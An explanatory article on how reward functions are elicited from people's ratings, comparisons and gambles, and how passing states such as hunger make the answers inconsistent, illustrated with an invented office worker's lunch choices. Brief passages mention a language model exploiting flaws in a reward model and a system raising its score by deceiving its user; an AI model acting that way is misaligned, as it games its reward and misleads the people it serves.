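# Eliciting a person's reward function from their own judgements, and how the answers depend on the person's state of mind

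## What is a person's reward function, and why ask the person for it?

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. Engineers use one to set the goal of an AI system, which they build to collect as much reward as it can. The rule is easy to write down for a game. For a system that works on behalf of a particular person, the numbers should reflect what that person wants, and nobody has a list of those numbers. The usual remedy is elicitation, which means asking the person questions and computing a reward function from the answers. But the person's state when answering, such as hunger, tiredness or low mood, may change the answers. If it does, it also changes the computed function, and the system may end up pursuing something the person wanted only briefly.

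### Rewards, policies and values

The idea of a reward function comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the number for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, gives examples of actions ranging from setting the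 voltage on a robot's motor to deciding whether to have lunch or go to graduate school. The chapter advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not their ideas about how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when this loses the game.

Ana, an invented office worker, has an AI assistant that orders her lunch. It can order a salad, which scores 4 for taste and 9 for health, or a burger, which scores 9 for taste and 3 for health. Her reward for a meal is a weighted sum of the two scores. When she has eaten, she weights taste and health 0.5 each, so the salad is worth 6.5 and the burger 6.0, and a policy that maximises her reward orders the salad. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, also uses a weighted sum of features to explain how engineers score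 the output of language models. The features there are numbers that a language model computes from a text, and LLaMA 7B computes 4,096 of them.

Reward belongs to a single step. The value of a state is the total reward a system or person can expect from that state onwards. A heavy lunch might bring a high reward at one o'clock and still have a low value, if it means dozing through the afternoon. The distinction matters for elicitation because someone who answers the question "how good is this?" may be reporting either quantity. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) has an example with two people who share one reward function: 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. One of them believes that a short path always leads from any corner to the goal, and so places a high value on corners. A researcher who took that person's judgements for rewards would conclude that the person likes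 corners, when really the two people want the same thing and hold different beliefs about how to get there. (The word "value" also has an unrelated use. As Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, points out, people who discuss AI alignment often mean a moral principle by it, and papers don't always say which sense they intend.)

Economists have an older term, utility, for a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. They often try to derive it from people's choices, an approach called revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the reward functions of machine learning back to this tradition. Its mathematical justification is a set of theorems showing that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, some utility function represents them. A reward function is roughly a utility function that assigns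 value one step at a time.

### Asking and watching

A system can learn how the world responds to its actions by collecting data on what happens. Rewards are harder to learn, and *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives two reasons: they vary from user to user, and nobody can observe them directly outside a few settings with simple, measurable performance. The system must therefore either ask the person or infer the rewards from the person's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. For example, Ana's assistant could infer what she likes from two years of her lunch receipts instead of asking her.

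Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover both approaches. The person picks an option c from a set of options C, and the probability of picking it is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the reward, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random; as β grows, the person almost always takes the option with the highest reward. Given a record of choices, a researcher can search for the reward function that makes the record most probable.

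Asking and watching differ in where the set C comes from. When the assistant asks "salad or burger?", it names the options itself. When it reads a receipt, it has to guess what else Ana could have bought. If the canteen had run out of salad that Thursday, the burger on the receipt doesn't show how she ranks the two. Jeon and colleagues call unstated option sets risky because a wrong guess about the options can produce wrong rewards. But watching works even when nobody could list all the options, such as the paths a robot arm might take. It also picks up information that people never meant to give. For example, Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between doing that and leaving it running.

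Both approaches assume that departures from the best choice are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors are often systematic, as when the wording of a question or a number mentioned beforehand pushes answers in a particular direction. No value of β can represent a bias in one direction, and hunger presumably causes such a bias. Asking also assumes that the person can imagine the outcome, will report what they want rather than what sounds respectable, and will still want it when it arrives.

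Passing states of mind also affect what we learn from watching a person, and for lunch the problem may be worse than with asking. Ana buys lunch when she is hungry, so her receipts mostly record what she wants when hungry. We can ask her at any hour, which is a decent reason to prefer asking, provided we think about when to ask.

A person can answer either by describing what they want in words or by choosing between concrete options. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and one that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%. An agent needed only two of the earlier choices to predict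 as well as one with the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, agents did about as well as those working from choices, so words can apparently convey what a person wants, but people have trouble writing it down. Participants also had little idea which method suited them, and did no better than chance when they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them.

The gap of three percentage points is small, and about a quarter of the participants did better with their written instructions. The experiment also doesn't test how well the agents predict people whose state has changed. It took 27 minutes on average, so participants were in much the same state as when they supplied the data.

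### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of elicitation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the original ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard approach at OpenAI with a model named InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write and judge text, and worked in three steps.

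1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer and gives any answer a single score.
3. The researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human judgements.

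In the third step, engineers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model might produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model without being any better.

Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values more broadly.

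This procedure relies mostly on comparisons because they are easy to give. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as politeness or tone rarely have a single correct version to copy. Engineers usually convert comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards.

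RLHF is now only one part of the training a language model receives after its initial training on text. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* places it beside a newer method that rewards answers whose correctness can be verified, as in mathematics. Human judgement still supplies the reward for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert sees a mismatch here, because reinforcement learning was developed with fixed rewards, where the same action in the same state always earns the same number, but human preferences drift. They may drift even while one person works through a long batch of comparisons, which the training treats as independent. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues give, a data point consists of a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, with no record of the condition of the person who chose.

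### One person, several reward functions

Hunger changes Ana's weights. When she is hungry, taste gets 0.7 and health 0.3.

| Ana's state | Weight on taste | Weight on health | Salad | Burger | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | Salad |
| Hungry | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.2 | Burger |

Her ranking reverses even though the meals are the same. If w is the weight on taste and 1 − w the weight on health, the salad is worth 9 − 5w and the burger 3 + 6w. The two are equal at w = 6/11, or about 0.545, so she switches from the salad to the burger if hunger raises her weight on taste from just 0.5 to 0.55.

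*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a person's reward function as the output of the best available reward-learning method, run on the person in their current cognitive state, θ. This output, R_θ, describes how the person in that state would evaluate any step from one state of the world to the next. On this definition, a reward function is always relative to a method and a state, so Ana has at least two. The paper doesn't assume that anyone can tell whether one of these rows is her real reward function and the other a distortion.

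A person's cognitive state is everything in them that affects their evaluations, including beliefs, biases, moods and visceral factors. Visceral factors are bodily drives and strong feelings, such as hunger, craving or pain, that change what a person wants while they last. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods capture all of this without separating it. A method that learns from clicks may infer that people prefer clickbait. One that learns from a weak chess player's moves may infer that the player is trying to lose, and one that learns from somebody eating a doughnut will infer that they wanted it, even if they had said beforehand that they wouldn't. This is why Carroll and colleagues write about cognitive states and avoid saying that the methods learn preferences.

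Carroll and colleagues are not entirely comfortable with what this definition implies. They find it debatable whether eating breakfast changes a person's reward, even though the person then doesn't want an assistant to serve breakfast. They are inclined to think that satiation, visceral factors and changes of belief generally should not count as changes of reward. But excluding hunger would first require removing it from the learned function, and they regard separating all such factors from preferences as very challenging. They therefore leave the question open, so what counts depends on which factors the current method can separate from preferences.

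The breakfast case is probably easier than Ana's. A second breakfast on a full stomach is a different and less pleasant event than the first, so an engineer can record fullness as part of the state of the world and keep a single reward function that gives breakfast a low number when the eater is full. This also works for Ana if she eats right after answering, since a burger may really be worth more to a hungry person. But suppose the assistant asks about tomorrow's lunch twice, once just before she eats today and once just after. Both answers are about the same meal, and she will be equally hungry for it either way, so if they consistently differ, the difference comes from her state when she answered. Even if the assistant records her hunger, it won't know which answer to act on. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about adding θ to the state of an MDP.

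Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. A designer could model them separately, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the designer must still decide which beliefs to use in the evaluation. If the evaluation uses the user's actual beliefs, the system may be able to raise its score by deceiving the user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses separate variables for the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs, all of which change over time. The system still has to estimate the preferences and beliefs from behaviour, feedback and language, the same mixed signals that existing methods use.

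Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a person has one true reward function. Even if there is one, they think it could be found only with a method that corrects for every bias and passing state in the person's answers, or from a person whose answers have none. They expect neither to be available in practice.

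## How can people assign values to outcomes directly?

The simplest way to find out what a lunch is worth to Ana is to ask her for a number. She might rate the meal on a scale, or signal approval and disapproval while the assistant works. Less directly, she might say how big a gamble she would take to get a better meal. Researchers have turned all of these answers into reward functions, and each conversion depends on an assumption about what her answers mean.

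### Ratings on a scale

Comparing two options doesn't let a person say that both are bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by showing people one short video of a simulated robot at a time and asking them to assign it to a class such as "bad", "ok" or "good".

A neural network predicts a reward for each step in the video, and the program adds these up and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. It must then settle where "bad" stops and "ok" starts, so it places the boundaries to make each class hold as many videos as the person put there. For example, suppose Ana rates ten lunches and calls five bad, three ok and two good. The program sorts the lunches by predicted reward, puts one boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth, and puts the other halfway between the eighth and ninth. If R is a lunch's predicted total, and B_i and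 B_{i+1} are the boundaries of class i, the probability that Ana chooses that class is proportional to

exp(−k · (R − B_i) · (R − B_{i+1})).

The exponent is positive only when R lies between the two boundaries, and it peaks halfway between them. The constant k reflects how closely her ratings follow the predicted totals. Training adjusts the network to make her actual ratings as probable as possible.

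White and colleagues tested the method on 20 people, who spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but fewer than 9 comparisons, probably because each comparison meant watching two videos. The robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better, and participants found rating less demanding. In a separate test, one of the researchers used between two and eight classes, and the robot learned better with three to seven than with two or eight. With too many classes, a rater may struggle to say what each one means. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method by also using the ratings to train the policy directly, on the idea that a good policy should stay further from behaviour that people rated low.

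*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) drops the boundaries and keeps only the order of the classes. Its program repeatedly draws one video from each class, ranks the videos by predicted reward, and adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared difference between the videos' ranks and their ratings. If three videos have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

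They proved that, under certain assumptions, the reward functions with the smallest error are exactly those that score every higher-rated video above every lower-rated one. One assumption is that the person rates without noise, from a single fixed reward function. If Ana calls the same salad good on Monday and bad on Tuesday, no function can fit both ratings. The program will still produce a reward function, because it only has to make the error small, but the proof no longer applies.

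### A trainer's live signals

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a program learns from a person who watches it act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. In the paper's Tetris experiment, trainers could press a key several times to make the signal stronger.

1. It predicts what signal the trainer would give for each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.
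2. If the trainer presses a key, it compares the signal with its prediction and adjusts its model to reduce the difference.
3. If the trainer does nothing, it leaves the model alone, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

People take time to react, so in fast tasks the program spreads each signal over several recent actions. In one task, a simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's reaction time was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. An action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the key press therefore gets 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%, of the credit.

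TAMER treats the signal as an assessment of the action that already includes its later consequences, so it doesn't add up future signals as a reinforcement learning system would add up rewards. In the terms used earlier, it treats the signal as a value rather than a reward. If Ana disapproves of a heavy lunch because it will make her sleepy at three o'clock, TAMER will learn to avoid heavy lunches without needing any information about the afternoon. But if she judges only how the food tastes, TAMER will order whatever tastes best, even if it makes her sleepy later. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) similarly notes that when trainers reward single steps, TAMER maximises the immediate signal and ends up with a bad policy.

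The signal may also be a teaching tactic. Knox and Stone suggested that trainers who weren't seeing the action they wanted should give more disapproval and less approval until it appeared, and then reward it heavily. A trainer who follows this advice gives the same action a different signal depending on how the training is going.

Even so, TAMER learned quickly. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. This shows that people can teach a task with a known score in a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that the learned numbers match what a trainer wants when there is no score to check them against.

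### Why the same number can mean different things

A rating of 7 has no fixed meaning. Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose how many classes to use when rating simulated robots, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The raters often gave different ratings to videos that earned similar scores on the task's built-in measure. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about things the measure leaves out. They may be right, but inattention or a changing standard would produce the same pattern.

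White and colleagues' method handles differences between people fairly well, as long as each person gets a separate model. If a strict rater calls eight lunches out of ten bad, the boundary moves up. Differences within one person are harder to handle, because the program fits a single set of boundaries to all of that person's ratings. White and colleagues name fatigue and wandering attention as likely causes of inconsistent ratings, and leave the problem to future work.

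Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, but they didn't test this. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for this effect in data from 50 people who had scored programs continuously between −1 and 1 while the programs learned three games. In the two games that involved exploring, the same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen interpret this as drift over time. Their plots don't show when each score was given, so they are better evidence of inconsistency than of drift.

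Trainers also don't spread their judgements evenly over time. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that people in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. Since TAMER doesn't count silence as feedback, its model would mostly reflect the standards people held at the start.

Ji and Chen's remedy is to trust the scores only over short periods. They take ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, and turn them into 45 comparisons between pairs, treating differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. They train a reward model on these comparisons, which aren't affected by a shift that changes all the scores equally. If hunger made Ana rate every meal two points higher, for instance, the comparisons would stay the same.

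But in the earlier example, hunger lowered Ana's score for the salad and raised her score for the burger. Short periods don't solve this problem, because her comparisons are consistent within any five seconds but favour the burger before lunch and the salad after it. Ji and Chen also combine the models of many evaluators by a kind of vote, which worked well in their games. For an assistant that serves only Ana, other people's votes would be irrelevant.

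### The standard gamble

Decision analysts have a way to give the numbers a fixed meaning, called the standard gamble. It starts by setting the best possible outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The person then considers some outcome in between, such as a salad for certain, against a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. They state the p at which they would be equally happy with either. The gamble is worth

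p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so the salad must be worth p as well.

Suppose Ana's best meal scores 10 for both taste and health, and her worst scores 0 for both. Her earlier weights then give the salad a value of 0.65 when she has eaten and 0.55 when she is hungry. So when she has eaten, she should be indifferent between the salad and a gamble with a 65% chance of the best meal and a 35% chance of the worst.

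A general rise in appetite no longer affects the answer, because it also shifts the values of the best and worst meals, which define the scale. A change in how the salad compares with those meals still affects it. The method also assumes that people value a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes. Someone who dislikes uncertainty for its own sake will demand a higher chance of the best meal before giving up the salad, so the method will overstate the salad's value.

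Naming an exact probability is hard. Ana would find it easier to say whether she prefers the salad or a fixed chance, say 62%, of the best meal. If she chooses the salad, it is worth at least 0.62 to her. A question like this, which tests only whether a reward exceeds some threshold, is called a bound query.

### Choosing a policy from bounds

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier built a complete elicitation procedure from bound queries. The procedure keeps an upper and a lower bound on each reward and stops querying once it can choose a good policy, so it doesn't need to determine every reward exactly.

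To choose, it uses regret, the amount a policy loses compared with the best policy available. Let V(π, r) be the expected total reward of policy π when the reward function is r. The regret of π under r is

regret(π, r) = max V(π′, r) − V(π, r),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Many reward functions fit the bounds, so the system finds the one that would make π look worst. That gives the worst-case regret of π, and the system picks the policy for which this number is smallest. If the number is 0.05, no other policy can be better by more than 0.05, whichever of the remaining reward functions is the true one.

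The procedure then works as follows.

1. Start with a lower and an upper bound for every reward.
2. Find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Stop if that regret is low enough.
3. Choose a reward to ask about, and ask whether it is at least the midpoint between its bounds.
4. Replace the lower bound with the midpoint if the answer is yes, or the upper bound if it is no. Go back to step 2.

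Suppose Ana has eaten, so the salad is worth 0.65 to her and the burger 0.60. Her assistant knows only that the salad is worth between 0.5 and 0.9, and the burger between 0.4 and 0.9. It keeps asking about the meal with the wider range until the worst-case regret is at most 0.05.

| Question | Answer | Salad | Burger | Worst-case regret of ordering salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.40 |
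| Is the burger worth at least 0.65? | No | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Is the salad worth at least 0.7? | No | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Is the burger worth at least 0.525? | Yes | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.525 to 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Is the salad worth at least 0.6? | Yes | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.525 to 0.65 | 0.05 |

The worst case for ordering the salad is that the salad is worth as little as possible and the burger as much as possible. Ordering the burger has a higher worst-case regret in every row, so the assistant always picks the salad. It stops after four questions, without having established that the salad is better. The second and third questions did not reduce the regret, because they moved bounds that don't affect the salad's worst case.

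More questions can be wasted in larger problems, so Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing what to ask. The first always asks about the reward with the widest range of possible values. The second multiplies the width of each range by how often the reward would be collected, either under the policy the system currently favours or under the rival policy that could outperform it by the most, and asks about the reward with the highest result. The second method therefore asks nothing about rewards that neither policy ever collects.

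They tested both on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and five actions, giving 50 rewards to learn. With the second rule, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. Most of the rewards were still highly uncertain, since the ranges kept 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range cut this to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

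In a larger problem, the system had to share computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the system asked about only 12% of the combinations. Regan and Boutilier also tried a more cautious approach, which favours the policy with the highest guaranteed reward, and it asked about 68%.

In these experiments, a program rather than a person answered every question, using a hidden reward function and never making a mistake. Fifty questions is also a lot to ask a person about a problem with ten states. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, note that preference surveys usually stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring people. Spreading the questions over several days would make them bearable, but Ana might then answer some when hungry and others after a meal.

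### When the answers contradict each other

Suppose the assistant questions Ana on Monday and Tuesday and pools her answers. On Monday she has just eaten and values the salad at 0.65. She chooses it over a 62% chance of the best meal, so the assistant records that the salad is worth at least 0.62. On Tuesday she is hungry and values the salad at 0.55. She chooses a 58% chance of the best meal over the salad, so the assistant records that the salad is worth at most 0.58.

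Ana reported her preferences correctly both times, but no number is both at least 0.62 and at most 0.58, so no reward function remains. The worst-case regret is undefined because there are no reward functions to take the worst case over, and the assistant can't recommend any lunch.

The assistant can at least tell that something is wrong. If it had followed Regan and Boutilier's procedure across both days, it would have missed the problem, because it would have asked only about values between the current bounds. After Monday's answer, the range for the salad would run from 0.62 to 1. On Tuesday the assistant would ask about 0.81, then 0.715, then 0.6675, and hungry Ana would say no each time, so the range would close in on 0.62. If she had been hungry on Monday and had eaten before Tuesday's questions, the range would have started with a top of 0.58, and she would have said yes each time,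 pushing the estimate up to 0.58. The estimate depends on which state came first and matches her judgement in neither. *Repair preference elicitation* (Adam and Destercke, 2022) describes the general problem that once a wrong answer has excluded the true model, further questions only narrow the remaining range and never bring the true model back.

Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work, and other researchers have since allowed for them in several ways. Vayanos and colleagues, who wanted to help a Los Angeles agency allocate scarce housing, assume that answers may be wrong by a limited amount. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) tests two such limits, one on the total size of the errors and one on the number of wrong answers.

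For Ana, limiting the total size means that the salad may be worth less than 0.62 or more than 0.58, as long as the two violations add up to no more than some budget. The smallest budget that leaves any reward function is 0.04. It puts the salad between 0.58 and 0.62, a range that contains neither of her actual values. A budget of 0.10 widens the range to between 0.52 and 0.68, which contains both. But if the assistant repeats the two questions in the same two states, each pair of answers adds at least 0.04 to the total violation, so any fixed budget will eventually be too small. Ten pairs would need a budget of at least 0.40. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), which used the method of Vayanos and colleagues to ask online workers about priorities among COVID-19 patients, lets the tolerance depend on how many questions the person has answered.

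If the assistant assumes that at most one answer is wrong, it can discard either one. The salad is then worth at most 0.58 or at least 0.62, which rules out only the values in between. Both of Ana's values remain possible, as do nearly all others.

A response model avoids hard limits. Under a logistic model like the one commonly used for comparisons, every answer is possible, but some are less likely than others. If all values were equally likely to begin with, Ana's two answers make 0.60 the most probable value. This is a sensible estimate if she has one fixed value and answers a little carelessly, but she has two values, neither of which is 0.60.

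Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, ask the person how confident they are in each answer. An answer given with confidence 0.8 lowers the possibility of conflicting values from 1 to 0.2 rather than excluding them. Suppose Ana is 0.8 confident after eating and 0.6 confident when hungry, and the assistant gives each value the lowest possibility that either answer allows. Values of at least 0.62 then have a possibility of 0.4, and all lower values have 0.2. Because no value has a possibility of 1, the assistant can tell that the answers conflict, and it favours the one she was surer of. This helps if she is less sure of her mistaken answers. But hunger may not make her less sure, and if she had been more confident when hungry than after eating, the assistant would have favoured the hungry answer.

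All of these methods treat at least one of Ana's answers as an error. The assistant could instead record the state she was in when she gave each answer. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes such a state in its formal description of feedback, where every answer depends on a "human feedback state" that can cover what the person knows and how exhausted they are. If the assistant recorded hunger in the same way, Ana's answers would no longer contradict each other, because they would set bounds on two different reward functions. The assistant would then need to ask enough questions to learn both.

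## How is a reward function computed from choices between pairs?

If Ana picks the salad over the burger once, her assistant learns which meal she probably prefers, but not by how much. To estimate that, it needs to see many choices, because the more strongly she prefers the salad, the less often she will pick the burger.

### From choices to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every option a positive strength s. The chance that a person chooses A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

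P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Rewards can be negative and strengths can't, so the model sets s = exp(r), where r is the reward. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards, usually written σ(r_A − r_B). It is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula with two options and β = 1.

The formula can also be solved for the difference in rewards. The odds of choosing A, P/(1 − P), equal exp(r_A − r_B), so r_A − r_B = ln(P/(1 − P)). Suppose the assistant asks Ana "salad or burger?" 100 times, always after she has eaten, and she picks the salad 62 times. The implied difference is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, which is close to the 0.5 difference between the rewards she was given earlier, 6.5 and 6.0. But 100 answers give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1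 to 0.9.

Nobody asks the same question 100 times in practice. The assistant will have a few answers about each of many pairs, so it looks for the rewards that make the whole record most probable. If the answers are independent, the probability of the record, called the likelihood, is the product of

σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the comparisons. For Ana's 100 answers this is σ(d)^62 · (1 − σ(d))^38, where d is the difference in rewards. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives 62 · (1 − σ(d)) = 38 · σ(d), which holds when σ(d) = 0.62, so maximising the likelihood gives 0.49 again. With many pairs there is usually no neat solution, and a program improves the rewards in small steps.

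Engineers usually report the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities. A lower loss is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Even the best possible model of Ana's answers has a loss of 0.66, because she is close to indifferent.

The method becomes more useful when options share features. Ana's reward is a weighted sum of taste and health, so if taste has weight w, the salad's reward exceeds the burger's by 6 − 11w. Setting this difference to 0.49 gives w = 0.50, and the assistant can now score meals she has never compared.

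The assistant can also test the model's predictions. If Ana picks the salad over the burger 62% of the time, and the burger over soup 62% of the time, the differences in reward add up to 0.98, so she should pick the salad over soup 73% of the time. If she mostly picks the soup, no set of rewards fits all three results. This could happen if she compares salad and soup on warmth but the other pairs on taste. Lambert describes preference modelling as, at best, a compression of many dimensions into a single number.

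### What the choices leave open

The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so 6.5 and 6.0 fit Ana's choices exactly as well as 0.5 and 0. This doesn't matter if the assistant must order one of the two meals, but it does if the assistant can also order nothing, because Ana's choices don't show whether either meal is better than no lunch. Adding "no lunch" to the comparisons would solve this.

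The same gap can ruin a robot's behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but the robot now gains 1 point per step and earns the most by never reaching the goal. When Knox and colleagues ignored this problem in tasks that end at a goal, learning failed badly.

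The choices don't fix the scale either. Ana's choices depend only on her reliability, β, multiplied by the difference in rewards. A difference of 0.49 with β = 1 predicts the same 62% as a difference of 0.245 with β = 2. So the assistant can't tell whether a person cares a lot and answers carelessly or cares less and answers carefully. If Ana became careless and picked the salad only 55% of the time, the computed difference would fall to 0.20, even though she liked the meals as much as before. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but the scale matters when engineers weigh the reward against something else, such as the penalty in RLHF for drifting from the starting model.

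Someone who never makes a mistake reveals less about how strongly they prefer one option to another. If Ana picked the salad all 100 times, the likelihood would keep rising as the estimated difference in reward grew, so no finite estimate would be best. Knox and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfectly consistent person who compares only the outcomes will rank the prize first, the safe option second and the loss last in either case, so we can't tell from their answers whether to gamble. We could tell if they compared the gamble itself with the safe option, as in the standard gamble.

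### Choosing the next question

Since people tire of answering, the assistant should ask whatever it expects to learn most from. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use a standard measure called information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer.

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose the assistant has narrowed Ana's weight on taste to either 0.5 or 0.7, which are equally likely, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. It can ask her to choose between the salad and the burger, or between pasta (7 for taste, 5 for health) and curry (6 for both).

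| Question | Chance of first meal if weight is 0.5 | Chance of first meal if weight is 0.7 | Uncertainty about the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad or burger? | 62% | 15% | 0.96 bits | 0.175 bits |
| Pasta or curry? | 50% | 60% | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits |

If the assistant asks her to choose between the salad and the burger, there is a 39% chance that she picks the salad, which would raise the probability of the lower weight from 50% to 80% and leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If she picks the burger, the probability falls to 31% and 0.89 bits remain. The expected remaining uncertainty is about 0.825 bits, down from 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.175 bits. The assistant is slightly less sure how she would choose between pasta and curry, but that question would yield only one twenty-fifth as much information because she is almost equally likely to pick either dish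 whichever weight is right.

The two weights are Ana's weights when she has eaten and when she is hungry, so the best question for telling them apart is also the one whose answer hunger changes most. This should be common, because questions chosen for their sensitivity to the weights will also be sensitive to any passing state that affects the weights. Asking fewer questions also gives each answer more influence. An assistant that asked Ana before lunch would probably hear "burger" and raise the probability of the higher weight to 69% after one question.

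Most programs look only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is generally too hard to compute. Bose and colleagues tested how many questions this saves, using simulated users with different tastes in explanations, such as formal or chatty. Five well-chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones. The bigger gain came from patterns across people, such as people who dislike a chatty tone often wanting formal definitions. When the researchers removed these patterns, further questions barely helped.

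*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) also tested adaptive questions on answers from a survey of people's values. According to *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), the adaptive questions had an advantage in that test only when few were asked. Wang and colleagues note that a fixed list can be safer when the program's assumptions about people are wrong, because those assumptions then can't also affect which questions are asked. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that decides both what to ask and when to stop. It ends the session once the best remaining question is expected to yield less than a set fraction of what the best question was expected to yield at the start.

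### From neural networks to current practice

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared short clips of simulated robots and video games. The program added up a network's predicted rewards over each clip, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the two totals into the probability that a person would choose each clip. Meanwhile, a second network learned to act in ways that increased the predicted reward, and its behaviour provided new clips to compare.

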